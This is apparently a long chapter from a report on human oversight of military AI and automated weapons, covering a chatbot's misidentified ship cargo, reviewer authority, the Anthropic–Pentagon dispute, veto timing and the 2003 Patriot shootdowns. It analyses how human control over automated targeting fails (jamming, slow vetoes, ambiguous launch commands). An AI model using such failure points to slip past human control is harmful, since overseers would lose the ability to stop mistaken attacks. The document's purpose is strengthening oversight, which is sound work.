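In September 2026 CNN reported that such text had nearly led to an armed boarding. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report was about a Chinese ship in the Middle East supposedly carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

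An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format for intelligence reports, and sent it out (Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*). Military planners relied on the report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air (also reported in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*).

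Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The published accounts don't explain what prompted the closer look, so the episode is poor evidence that a dependable check existed. According to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, it is also unknown which checks the report passed before it reached the people planning the boarding, and whether the analyst knew about the mistake.

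All these details come from CNN's unnamed sources, four of whom said preparations were well advanced. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, as The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* also notes. Three senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate this case and Minab, but their letter relies on press reports and does not independently confirm them (Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*).

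Many outlets call the error a hallucination, meaning that the model made something up, but the reports are equally consistent with the model misreading genuine documents. A reviewer could catch an invented document by looking for it and failing to find it. A misread document exists and its link works, so someone who understands shipping manifests has to read it to catch the error. The story has also changed in the retelling, from components of a weapons programme on CNN to "nuclear arms on board" in TechRadar's headline.

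The standard format probably did much to mislead officers, who are used to trusting documents that look like that. US officials told CNN that there is no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in an operation. A recipient would have needed the original manifest and a notice that a chatbot had interpreted it.

### Whether explanations help

Developers often propose that a system explain its outputs so that a reviewer can see where the reasoning went wrong. A nomination might come with the features that most influenced it, or a paragraph of reasons. This can work. If the Minab file had included the reason "listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, imagery from 2019," a reviewer might have asked for a newer picture.

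Experimental evidence supports this hope. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer easier than solving the maze. A path drawn through a difficult maze is one such explanation, since anyone can see whether it crosses a wall.

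*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports less encouraging findings. People judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their performance, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

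In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see exactly how the model calculated its price were worse than the others at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

None of these volunteers reviewed targets, and a trained analyst may question an explanation more closely. But an analyst's experience cannot supply a fact that the system lacks, and an explanation based on an outdated record repeats the outdated information. A language model's explanation of its answer is also generated text, and it may not describe how the model reached that answer.

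The maze result suggests buying systems whose explanations let the reviewer test the output against something she can see for herself, such as a dated photograph or the relevant line of a manifest. An explanation that only makes the conclusion sound reasonable may leave her worse off than no explanation.

### Assessment questions

**Can the reviewer reach the source data and its date?** The buyer should pick a random sample of nominations and ask reviewers to find the original image, intercept or document behind each one, along with its collection date. An observer should time them, because a reviewer with ten minutes cannot use a source that takes twenty minutes to open. The buyer should also include some recently edited records that contain old images, to test whether reviewers notice the images' age. If a language model wrote any of the text, the file should identify that text and include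 the original. The buyer should halt if the screen shows only the date of a record's last update, or if neither the reviewer nor a named colleague has permission to open the source.

**Does the system show what it left out and when it is operating outside tested conditions?** Testers should plant a contradictory report, such as a note that a compound now contains a school, and check whether it reaches the reviewer. They should repeat this with a note in every database that analysts use, including those not connected to the system. The supplier should list the terrain, weather, sensors and types of target it tested, with the share of correct outputs at each confidence score for each type. The buyer should then run the system in conditions not on the list, where it should warn the user or withhold its score. The purchase should stop if the system still displays 90 percent confidence when far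 fewer of its outputs are correct, or if contrary evidence disappears without any record.

**Is there a check that does not depend on the system?** The armed force should trace each confirmation back to the sensor or person it came from, then test the result in an exercise by altering one database entry and counting how many of the supposedly separate checks change. If they all change, they are really one check. A named person should be responsible for confirming what a building is used for now, from recent evidence that the system did not select. The answer is disqualifying if reviewers believe that the software looks for stale data but the supplier's contract does not require it to.

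## Reviewers without the authority or means to refuse

An analyst may find a recent photograph, recognise a playground in it and say so, and the strike can still go ahead. Better training, more time and fresher data are meant to help her get that far. Whether she then prevents the attack depends on the third factor in the formula, the chance that an objection takes effect.

### Four ways an objection can fail

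**Some reviewers have no formal authority**, because the rules let them comment but not stop anything. A proposal on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, suggests tagging AI-recommended targets when the model's training data is suspect. The tag "does not stop the strike" but changes the required paperwork and prompts a review afterwards. In a hypothetical case, a corporal tags a farmhouse at 02:10 because an ally updated the model that week, and the strike goes ahead at 02:12. The tag may improve next month's targeting, but it should not be counted as a veto.

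Reviewers have **no practical authority** when the rules allow refusal but people who refuse suffer for it. The Israeli sources described this kind of pressure when they said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced, though they did not describe a punishment for any particular refusal. An older case is documented in more detail. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre, correctly reported that a computer's warning of American missiles was a false alarm. He later said he was reprimanded for not keeping the log during the incident.

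**A reviewer may lack the technical means to refuse.** Suppose software nominates a building as a target, and the reviewer can only choose "approve" or "return for more work". A returned nomination reappears at the next refresh because the software ranks it again from the same data. Deleting it would also remove the building from a shared map on which another unit keeps notes about civilians. The reviewer approves it and telephones the aircrew, hoping that somebody answers. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that authorised people must be able to reject an output "without breaking workflow integrity". Here, that would mean being able to remove the nomination without changing the map.

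An armed force lacks **institutional control** when the supplier can change or withdraw the model and the force cannot inspect or replace it. This can happen even if everyone in the unit has the power to refuse. A public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is a documented example of part of this problem.

### The dispute over Claude

The Pentagon used Claude Gov, versions of Anthropic's language model for national security work, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, in part because it said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. Defense Secretary Hegseth replied that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. The government then designated the company a supply chain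 risk and ordered agencies to stop using its products.

Anthropic's power over the software fell short of a veto. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company had no access to the model after deployment and could not directly see how the Pentagon used it. Its restrictions were only contractual, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. In August the court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism.

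In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's commentary critical of the ruling, says that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared a redesign that would stop Claude from performing functions the Pentagon considered authorised by contract (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit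 Rehearing Bid* (2026)).

Neither court was deciding whether a reviewer could stop a strike. One of the disputed restrictions would have kept people involved in lethal decisions, so a supplier's influence doesn't always weaken oversight. But another supplier could impose conditions that weaken it, and the armed force would have the same difficulty replacing its software. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that the Pentagon required the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months while barring contractors from using it. Anthropic presented this as a contradiction. The six-month requirement also suggests that the Pentagon could not immediately do without the model.

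Wei and Shu describe several ways suppliers gain influence without ill intent, two of which affect reviewers directly. An update can change the kinds of error a model makes, so a unit whose reviewers caught 80 percent of errors in spring doesn't know what share they will catch in autumn. And if the unit cannot work without the model, its commander cannot realistically refuse to use it, even after losing confidence in it. Wei and Shu propose asking whether a mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. They disclose the architecture they argue for only in outline and report no experiment, but a buyer can apply the question to any system. A contract can secure the right to keep or restore an older version, but a unit still has to practise working without the model.

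### Why people with the power to object stay silent

Harper, Kidera and Cullen tested whether airline first officers would take over from a failing captain (*Study of Simulated Airline Pilot Incapacitation*, 1971). Captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated while landing in a flight simulator. In about a quarter of the flights, the aircraft hit the ground because the first officer did not take control. The first officers had working controls, and in a real aircraft their own lives would also have been at risk.

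In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (Hofling, Brotzman and colleagues, 1966), a doctor telephoned 22 nurses who didn't know him and ordered twice the maximum dose printed on a medicine's box. Twenty-one prepared to give it before an observer stopped them. *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (Rank and Jacobson, 1977) instead used a drug the nurses knew and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to comply. Both studies were small and other conditions differed, but the contrast suggests that knowing the subject and having a colleague to consult can matter as much as personal courage.

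More recent simulations show why people hesitate to challenge a superior. In an obstetric exercise in *Facing hierarchy*, a supervising physician endorsed a wrong decision. All the trainee doctors said the hierarchy made the situation difficult, even though the supervisor was played by a more senior trainee they knew. One assumed that the supervisor's experience must justify the decision. *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* also found junior team members reluctant to challenge a leader who was making poor decisions, but their main reason was that the patient could hear them, which assertiveness training would not have addressed. An analyst on a radio channel shared with aircrew and allied officers can also be overheard, and might object sooner through a private message to the commander.

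Nobody in these studies was under military command. A soldier who refuses an order risks prosecution, whereas a trainee doctor risks a bad evaluation. Simulations may also make dissent too easy. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, the actors playing physicians came across as dismissive rather than authoritative, and the facilitators wondered whether this had helped students to challenge them. But objecting could be easier for an analyst who messages her superior from another building and doesn't have to face him, and soldiers are used to fixed procedures for reporting problems. The studies suggest that silence is a likely problem in a targeting cell, but we can't predict from them how often it will occur.

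Aviation and medicine have developed scripts to make objections easier. Under the two-challenge rule, a junior team member who has raised a concern twice without an adequate answer takes over or calls in someone else. In advocacy-inquiry, a team member says what she has seen and asks for the other person's reasoning, as in "I see a playground in this image. What tells us it is still a barracks?" *Development of a scale to measure intrapersonal factors influencing speaking up* cites evidence that both are useful for trainee anaesthetists. An analyst with a script still needs someone she is allowed to call when her second challenge fails.

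### When the order is lawful but the facts may be wrong

Soldiers have a duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders, which the International Committee of the Red Cross lists as Rule 154 in its study of customary humanitarian law. An order is manifestly unlawful if its illegality would be obvious to an ordinary person, as with an order to shoot prisoners. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, a person who commits a war crime under orders can escape responsibility only if they were legally obliged to obey the order, they did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful.

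This duty gives little help to an analyst who doubts the target. "Destroy the rocket store" is a lawful order. If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the store is now a school, she is disputing a fact, and the order is still not manifestly illegal. She may also be wrong. Under the US Manual for Courts-Martial, military courts may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and subordinates disobey at their own peril. The duty protects people who recognise an atrocity, but most mistaken targets in this process look like ordinary ones.

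A better legal basis for her objection is the attacker's duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. She then only has to say that the verification is incomplete, not accuse her commander of ordering a crime. The Cove's draft script for legal officers includes a routine question about whether the evidence the unit holds, independent of the AI, shows a lawful target. A legal officer who has to answer that aloud before every strike can raise a doubt without appearing disloyal.

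### The commander's objection

Armed forces rely on unity of command, the principle that one commander directs the forces working towards an objective and answers for the result. An analyst may see only one building, while the commander knows that the radar beside it threatens an aircraft due overhead in four minutes and that calling off the strike could kill its crew. If every analyst had a veto, one cautious or mistaken person could stop an operation without knowing its purpose, and nobody would clearly be in charge.

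The numbers support this concern. Suppose four reviewers each recognise 40 percent of wrong nominations and mistakenly object to 10 percent of correct ones, and that their errors are independent. Among 1,000 nominations, of which 100 are wrong, at least one reviewer would object to

*100 × (1 − 0.6⁴) = 87 wrong nominations*

*900 × (1 − 0.9⁴) = 310 correct nominations*

If each reviewer had a veto, the unit would stop most of its errors but lose a third of its legitimate targets. If a senior officer instead decided each objection, upholding 80 percent of the sound ones and 20 percent of the mistaken ones, the unit would stop 70 wrong attacks and lose 62 correct ones. These figures are invented, but they show that a power to pause a strike can preserve much of the benefit of a veto while losing far fewer legitimate targets. The senior officer would need 66 hours to decide 397 objections at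 ten minutes each.

Armed forces already let junior people stop dangerous activities in some settings. On US Army firing ranges, anyone who sees something unsafe may call a ceasefire, whatever their rank. This shows that an army can let a private stop an activity without putting him in command. It doesn't prove that the same rule would work in combat, because a range has no enemy and a ceasefire there only delays training.

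### Referral, a second approver and protection

Wei and Shu want ambiguous or high-consequence cases to go automatically to a higher level of review. This spares a junior analyst from going over her superior's head. Escalation works only if the strike is held until the senior officer decides, and if that officer can open the original evidence and isn't judged by the number of strikes. Some objections also need to go to someone outside the chain of command. Gaube and colleagues recommend that overseers report problems they cannot fix to people who can correct the system, such as developers. If an analyst rejects five nominations because of the same outdated map, a colonel can cancel the strikes, but someone still has to correct the map.

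A second approver suits a smaller number of dangerous cases. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) proposes allocating decisions by risk, with AI acting alone on routine tasks and people making the final decision on high-risk ones such as deploying autonomous weapons. The Cove applies a similar idea to targeting. A second officer would have to approve AI-recommended strikes above a set threshold, such as a given level of expected civilian harm, and each unit would specify that officer's rank and the maximum delay. The unit must also decide what happens when the delay runs out, because if the strike then proceeds, the second officer has no veto. Even a real veto adds little if both officers rely on the same label.

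Protected refusal means that nobody suffers for an objection made in good faith on the evidence available, even if it turns out to be wrong. The Cove's article ends with the line "You can say no" and an appeal to officers' courage and integrity, but none of its five draft procedures covers what would happen to an officer who refused. Formal protection is also hard to enforce, because a commander can comply with it and still give the objector a lukewarm performance report. It should be combined with referral, which makes objecting a normal step that many people take.

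When a strike can wait, the most promising arrangement lets the reviewer pause it, refers the case automatically and protects the person who paused it. The commander can still overrule the objection, but must sign the decision and give a reason. No study cited here has tested this combination in a military unit. When a missile is minutes away, there may be no time for referral, so the armed force must decide in advance who may stop the weapon and on what grounds.

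### Assessment questions

**Which posts have the authority to stop an attack, and has anyone used it in an exercise?** The armed force should list each post that can pause or cancel an attack at each stage, including on night shifts when the usual holder is absent. Observers should then give the most junior person on the list convincing evidence of an error while a senior officer presses for approval, and record whether the strike stops. The answer is disqualifying if the list names only "the operator" or "a human", if the person can only attach a comment, or if nobody has ever stopped an attack in an exercise that contained known errors.

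**What happens to a reviewer who refuses and turns out to be wrong?** The buyer should ask for the written policy and for anonymised records of past refusals, including the reviewers' later performance reports and postings. Interviewers from outside the unit should ask junior reviewers what they think would happen to them in that situation. A unit with no refusals on record has not shown that its policy works. The buyer should halt if staff can describe colleagues who suffered for objecting in good faith, or if the policy protects only refusals that prove correct, because a reviewer cannot know in advance which ones will.

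**Does the work continue safely after a rejection?** Testers should reject single nominations, then whole batches, and check that the map, the queue and other units' records remain intact and that rejected nominations return only with new evidence. They should also switch off the supplier's model without warning and see whether the unit can continue with an older version, another product or manual methods. A system fails if a rejection erases information that others need, if a rejected nomination comes back without new evidence, or if losing the supplier would force commanders to choose between a model they distrust and no picture of the battlefield.

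## Intervention that comes too late

An operator can recognise an error, have full authority to stop the attack and press a working button, and still fail because the weapon hits before the command reaches it. The chance that an objection takes effect in time is the last factor in the formula for stopping an error. This chance matters most for operators on the loop, since an autonomous weapon attacks unless they act. But a person in the loop can also intervene too late if software discarded the better options before anyone saw them.

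### The stopping-time condition

A veto is useful only if

*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit + time to stop < veto window*

In a hypothetical case, a munition circling over a town selects a van and dives at it. The dive lasts 10 seconds, and the operator has a stop button.

| Step | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The operator looks up from another screen and sees the dive | 4 |
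| Understand | She recognises the van as an ambulance | 3 |
| Decide | She makes up her mind to stop the attack | 2 |
| Transmit | Her command travels through a relay | 2 |
| Stop | The munition pulls up | 1 |
| Total | | 12 |

The munition hits the ambulance two seconds before it would have turned away. (The window runs until impact here, because the sum already includes the munition's reaction time.) The button would still pass a demonstration, because a tester who pressed it at the start of the dive would see the munition pull up three seconds later, seven seconds before it would have hit.

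The operator would have to notice the dive within two seconds to save the ambulance. An instant radio link would cut the total to 10 seconds, which is still too slow. Lengthening the window would help more. If the munition signalled its choice of target and circled for another 15 seconds before diving, she would have 25 seconds, though a moving target might escape in that time.

The average stopping time can be good even when some stops come too late. Suppose ten trials take 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 11, 12 and 13 seconds. The average is 9 seconds, which is inside the window, but three of the ten attacks would have gone ahead.

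### How long a supervisor needs to catch up

Three seconds is probably too little time for a supervisor who has only been watching to understand the situation. The supervisor first has to work out what the system is doing, which a person running it by hand would already roughly know.

Researchers have measured this delay in automated cars. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton found that 26 drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control when prompted in non-emergency conditions. Even after taking back control, drivers in *Transition to Manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014) needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

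Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) studied the step of understanding on its own in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* Volunteers watched animated traffic for 1 to 20 seconds and then placed the cars on a plan of the road. They stopped getting better at placing the cars after 7 to 12 seconds, but were still getting better at judging the cars' speeds at 20. Americans for Responsible Innovation relies partly on this study for its proposed five-second minimum, and argues that extra time brings little benefit after about seven seconds. That is roughly right for judging positions but not speeds, and an air-defence operator needs to know both.

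The operator watching the ambulance would need 16 seconds if understanding the situation took seven seconds instead of three. Trained crews with simpler displays may do better than drivers. But these researchers timed people from a prompt or a video, and a system that has mistaken an ambulance for a target doesn't alert the operator, who has to notice the mistake unprompted, perhaps after hours in which nothing happened. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air-defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

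### Lost contact and too many weapons

Sometimes the command to stop an attack never reaches the weapon. If an enemy jams the link during 15 percent of a weapon's attacks, operators can stop at most 85 percent of the wrong ones, however quickly they react.

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the British defence ministry's science laboratory, lists jamming among several conditions that can make live supervision infeasible. It also lists defences that must react faster than people can, information too complex to follow, and more weapons than people can supervise. The operator in the example could fail simply because she has too many munitions to supervise. If she has ten and two begin wrong dives at the same time, she spends nine seconds noticing, understanding and deciding about one, which leaves one second for the other.

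Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what a weapon does if it loses contact with its operator. If it breaks off its attack, an enemy can protect a headquarters with a jammer. If it carries on, the attack continues under jamming and the operator can no longer veto it. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers lost communications the strongest operational argument for autonomy, but points out that nobody can recall the weapon in those conditions.

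### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system, which fires interceptors at aircraft and missiles, puts its operators in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, reports that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, which was designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is crowded and mistakes are more likely.

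The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to direct every step of the defence. Hawley says the Army became overconfident after the war and reduced its crews' training and experience. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied."

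Early on March 23, 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria covered such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably lost power without warning the crew. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

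The summary does not state the firing mode, but it describes the crew as deciding and launching. The British board found that they had about one minute. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives less than ten seconds, but the board's figure is more reliable because it had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. A minute easily meets the stopping-time condition, since the crew only had to hold fire. However, they had little information on which to base a refusal, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no wider picture of the air traffic.

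Waiting would probably have helped, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the object had been a missile, a crew that waited could have died. American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

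**The F/A-18.** After this loss, commanders wanted a chance to check each target before launch. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On April 2, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for a decision, but the first available launcher fired because the batteries were in automatic mode. Hawley believes that the interceptor searched for the missile, found none, and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18. Its pilot, Nathan White, died.

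The director thought he still had a decision to make, but his order had already triggered the launch. Operators could still have aborted the interceptor in flight. An Army board believed there was enough evidence to do so and recommended reprimanding the director. Hawley considers the board's judgment hindsight. His account doesn't say how many seconds passed between launch and impact, so outsiders cannot check whether the director could have gathered that evidence and acted in time. The military took more than 20 months to release its investigation, which attributed the loss of the Navy jet to operators at two Patriot batteries (Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

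Patriot also worked as intended against missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, found that crews had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. The two friendly aircraft were 18 percent of Patriot's 11 targets, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Yet coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down an aircraft on only about one in 20,000 of them. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even very rare classification errors account for a large share of launches.

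After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can ask permission, and that luckily no more came. The rule was still in force when he wrote in 2017. By then the Army had also added oversight to its engagement decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but it had not made training much longer. Crews still made similar mistakes in tests, especially when events departed from the script. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command called for an identification check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. Both measures prevent the error at its source and take no time from the person at the launcher.

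Friendly fire in air defence has continued since. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many contributing problems, including the added stress of a drone and missile attack that came earlier than the crew expected.

### What air defence shows about supervision

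In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied several shootdowns in detail. They argue that automation has turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors whose role is both minimal and impossibly complex. Bainbridge described much the same role in industrial plants, but an air-defence operator may have only seconds to step in.

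They set three conditions for meaningful control, in addition to the ability to abort. The operator must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation around her, and be able to scrutinise the system's decision. She can learn the system's weaknesses months beforehand and, if the displays allow it, follow the air traffic throughout her shift. But she can scrutinise a particular decision only after the system has made it, during the veto window. Training and good displays matter mainly because they leave her more of that window for scrutiny.

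On January 8, 2020, an Iranian crew operating a Tor-M1 air-defence system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. According to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, tried to get authorisation but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to decide before he fired. Bode and Watts think the crew was probably operating the system manually, since an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to have confused them. If so, a person was fully in the loop. Iran had an interest in blaming one operator, so its account of the ten seconds may be unreliable.

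Bode and Watts chose to study shootdowns, which would exclude the nine Iraqi missiles, so their cases can show how supervision fails but not how often. The Patriot evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a crew can meet every formal requirement for human control and still lack the time or knowledge to correct a mistake.

### When software has already narrowed the choice

A commander with an hour to think can also intervene too late. Suppose planning software compares forty ways of attacking a warehouse and shows him only the three fastest. The options it leaves out include a strike at 3 a.m., when the street outside would be empty. He can refuse all three, but he can't choose the 3 a.m. strike because he never sees it.

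Software settings can determine even more than lists do. Suppose software scores 1,000 vans, of which 20 carry fighters. At a strict setting, it flags 10 of the fighters' vans and 5 others. At a looser setting, it flags 18 of the fighters' vans and 98 others. Whoever loosened the setting accepted 93 more wrong flags to find 8 more vans with fighters, or nearly 12 wrong flags for each van. An officer who receives the flagged vans one at a time may reject some of the 93, but he never gets to decide whether that trade-off was worth it.

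### Judgement exercised in advance

Every system has to balance missed threats against harm to people who pose no threat. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues that commanders and political leaders should set this balance openly for everyone before a system is deployed, because a tired operator will set it differently from one hour to the next. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong, without trying to overrule individual attacks. Santoro notes that American policy requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not specify when people exercise it.

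Boardman and McNeish describe the means of prior control, which include limits on time, place and behaviour, along with conditions under which a weapon must abort. For an autonomous weapon, these would work as follows:

- **Target types.** A weapon that may attack only incoming missiles cannot attack a van, provided it can tell them apart. The Tornado shows how much depends on that proviso.
- **Area.** An empty stretch of sea contains fewer things to mistake for a target than a town does.
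- **Duration.** Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each minute that a civilian vehicle enters the area. The chance that at least one does is about 10 percent over ten minutes and 70 percent over two hours, so a commander's assessment that the area is clear soon expires.
- **Design limits.** Engineers can make a weapon break off when a target slows down, when its sensors disagree or when it loses contact.

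Limits of this kind work even if nobody reacts in time. The British board thought Patriot's criteria should have been restricted to missiles Iraq had. If programmers had done that, the Tornado might have landed safely whatever the crew did.

### What planners fail to foresee

But planners also wrote the criteria that the Tornado matched, and other planners set its route home without accounting for where the Patriot batteries stood. A design mistake also spreads further than an operator's mistake. The coalition had about 60 Patriot units in the war, and a fault in their shared software could have affected all of them.

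People on the spot may notice something no planner thought of, such as a wedding party in a street that is usually empty. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) argues for this reason that people should stay involved in lethal decisions on the ground. A child crouching by a city road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and he thinks soldiers can weigh the context in a way that software cannot. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

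His own experience complicates the argument. In 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight, when his snipers, his machine-gunners and intercepted radio messages all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised fire. It hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, even though he was there in person and had excellent support. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped, as long as it left the decision to him.

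Santoro anticipates the point about unforeseen cases, asking why a stressed human would do better in a situation too new for a model trained on extensive data. One answer is that a confused person can hold fire. A model may still produce high-confidence outputs in conditions it was never trained on, and it will hold fire only if its designers found a way for it to detect such conditions. Santoro also assumes that the operator has no more information than the system. That was nearly true of the Tornado's attackers, but it is false of a soldier who can see the wedding party from a rooftop when the weapon carries only a radar.

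His alternative role for operators also has a weakness, because someone watching for a pattern has to wait until one appears. If 5 percent of a system's attacks are wrong and it takes three wrong attacks to raise the alarm, the system will on average have made 60 attacks by then. Intervening at that point can spare later victims, but not those of the first three wrong attacks.

Prior limits and late vetoes therefore protect against different errors, and the stopping-time condition shows how far to rely on each. A veto is worth having if operators can regularly stop an attack within the window and have information that the weapon lacks. If they can't regularly stop attacks in time, an armed force should count the veto as no protection and ask whether the limits alone would make the weapon acceptable. If they wouldn't, it should tighten them or keep the weapon out of that setting. The limits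 alone may be enough for defence against incoming missiles over open water, but probably not for a weapon that hunts vehicles in a town for two hours.

### Assessment questions

**What is the measured time from alarm to stop, under load?** Testers should introduce faults without warning, both after a long quiet period and while operators are busy with other weapons. Some faults should trigger no alarm, and testers should time those from when the error first becomes visible. They should report the time for each of the five steps and the share of attempts that came too late for the shortest window expected in use. Even if none of 60 attempts is late, the test supports only the claim that fewer than about 5 percent would be. The buyer should halt if the supplier measured only the time from pressing the button, if the operators knew when a fault was coming, or if the armed force counts the veto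 as a safeguard although it often comes too late.

**After which step can the attack no longer be stopped?** The supplier should list every command and setting that brings an attack closer, and state what can still stop the attack after each one. Testers should then ask operators during an exercise which mode the system is in and what the next command will do. They should also try each command in every mode, because a command that only prepares a weapon in one mode may fire it in another. The system is disqualified if a command that operators regard as preparation can start an attack, as happened with the F/A-18, or if operators often name the wrong mode.

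**What does the system do if it loses contact?** Testers should cut the link before launch, during the search and in the final approach. They should also test what happens when the operator still receives pictures but the weapon receives no commands. The commander who sets the weapon's limits should choose its behaviour for each case and give reasons. An interceptor may reasonably continue towards an incoming missile, while a weapon searching a town should break off. The buyer should reject a system if it continues beyond the approved time or area, if it gives the operator no sign that the link has failed, or if nobody in the armed force has chosen how it behaves without contact.

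## Responsibility shifted to the wrong person or to nobody

Suppose the munition hits the ambulance. The operator had a working stop button, so investigators can name her as responsible the same day. They would need longer to find the engineer who gave the munition a ten-second dive, or the officer who put ten munitions under one operator. If they blame only her, her replacement will have the same ten seconds to stop a strike.

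An inquiry can also close without a finding against anyone, because the engineer built what the contract asked for, the officer followed the staffing plan, and the operator did what she could. As when the wrong person is blamed, the people who could prevent the next such attack have no reason to change anything.

Reviewers notice how their organisation assigns blame. A reviewer who expects to be blamed whatever she does may reject sound nominations to protect herself. If she expects to be excused as long as she followed the software, she has little reason to open the file.

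### The person nearest the accident

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

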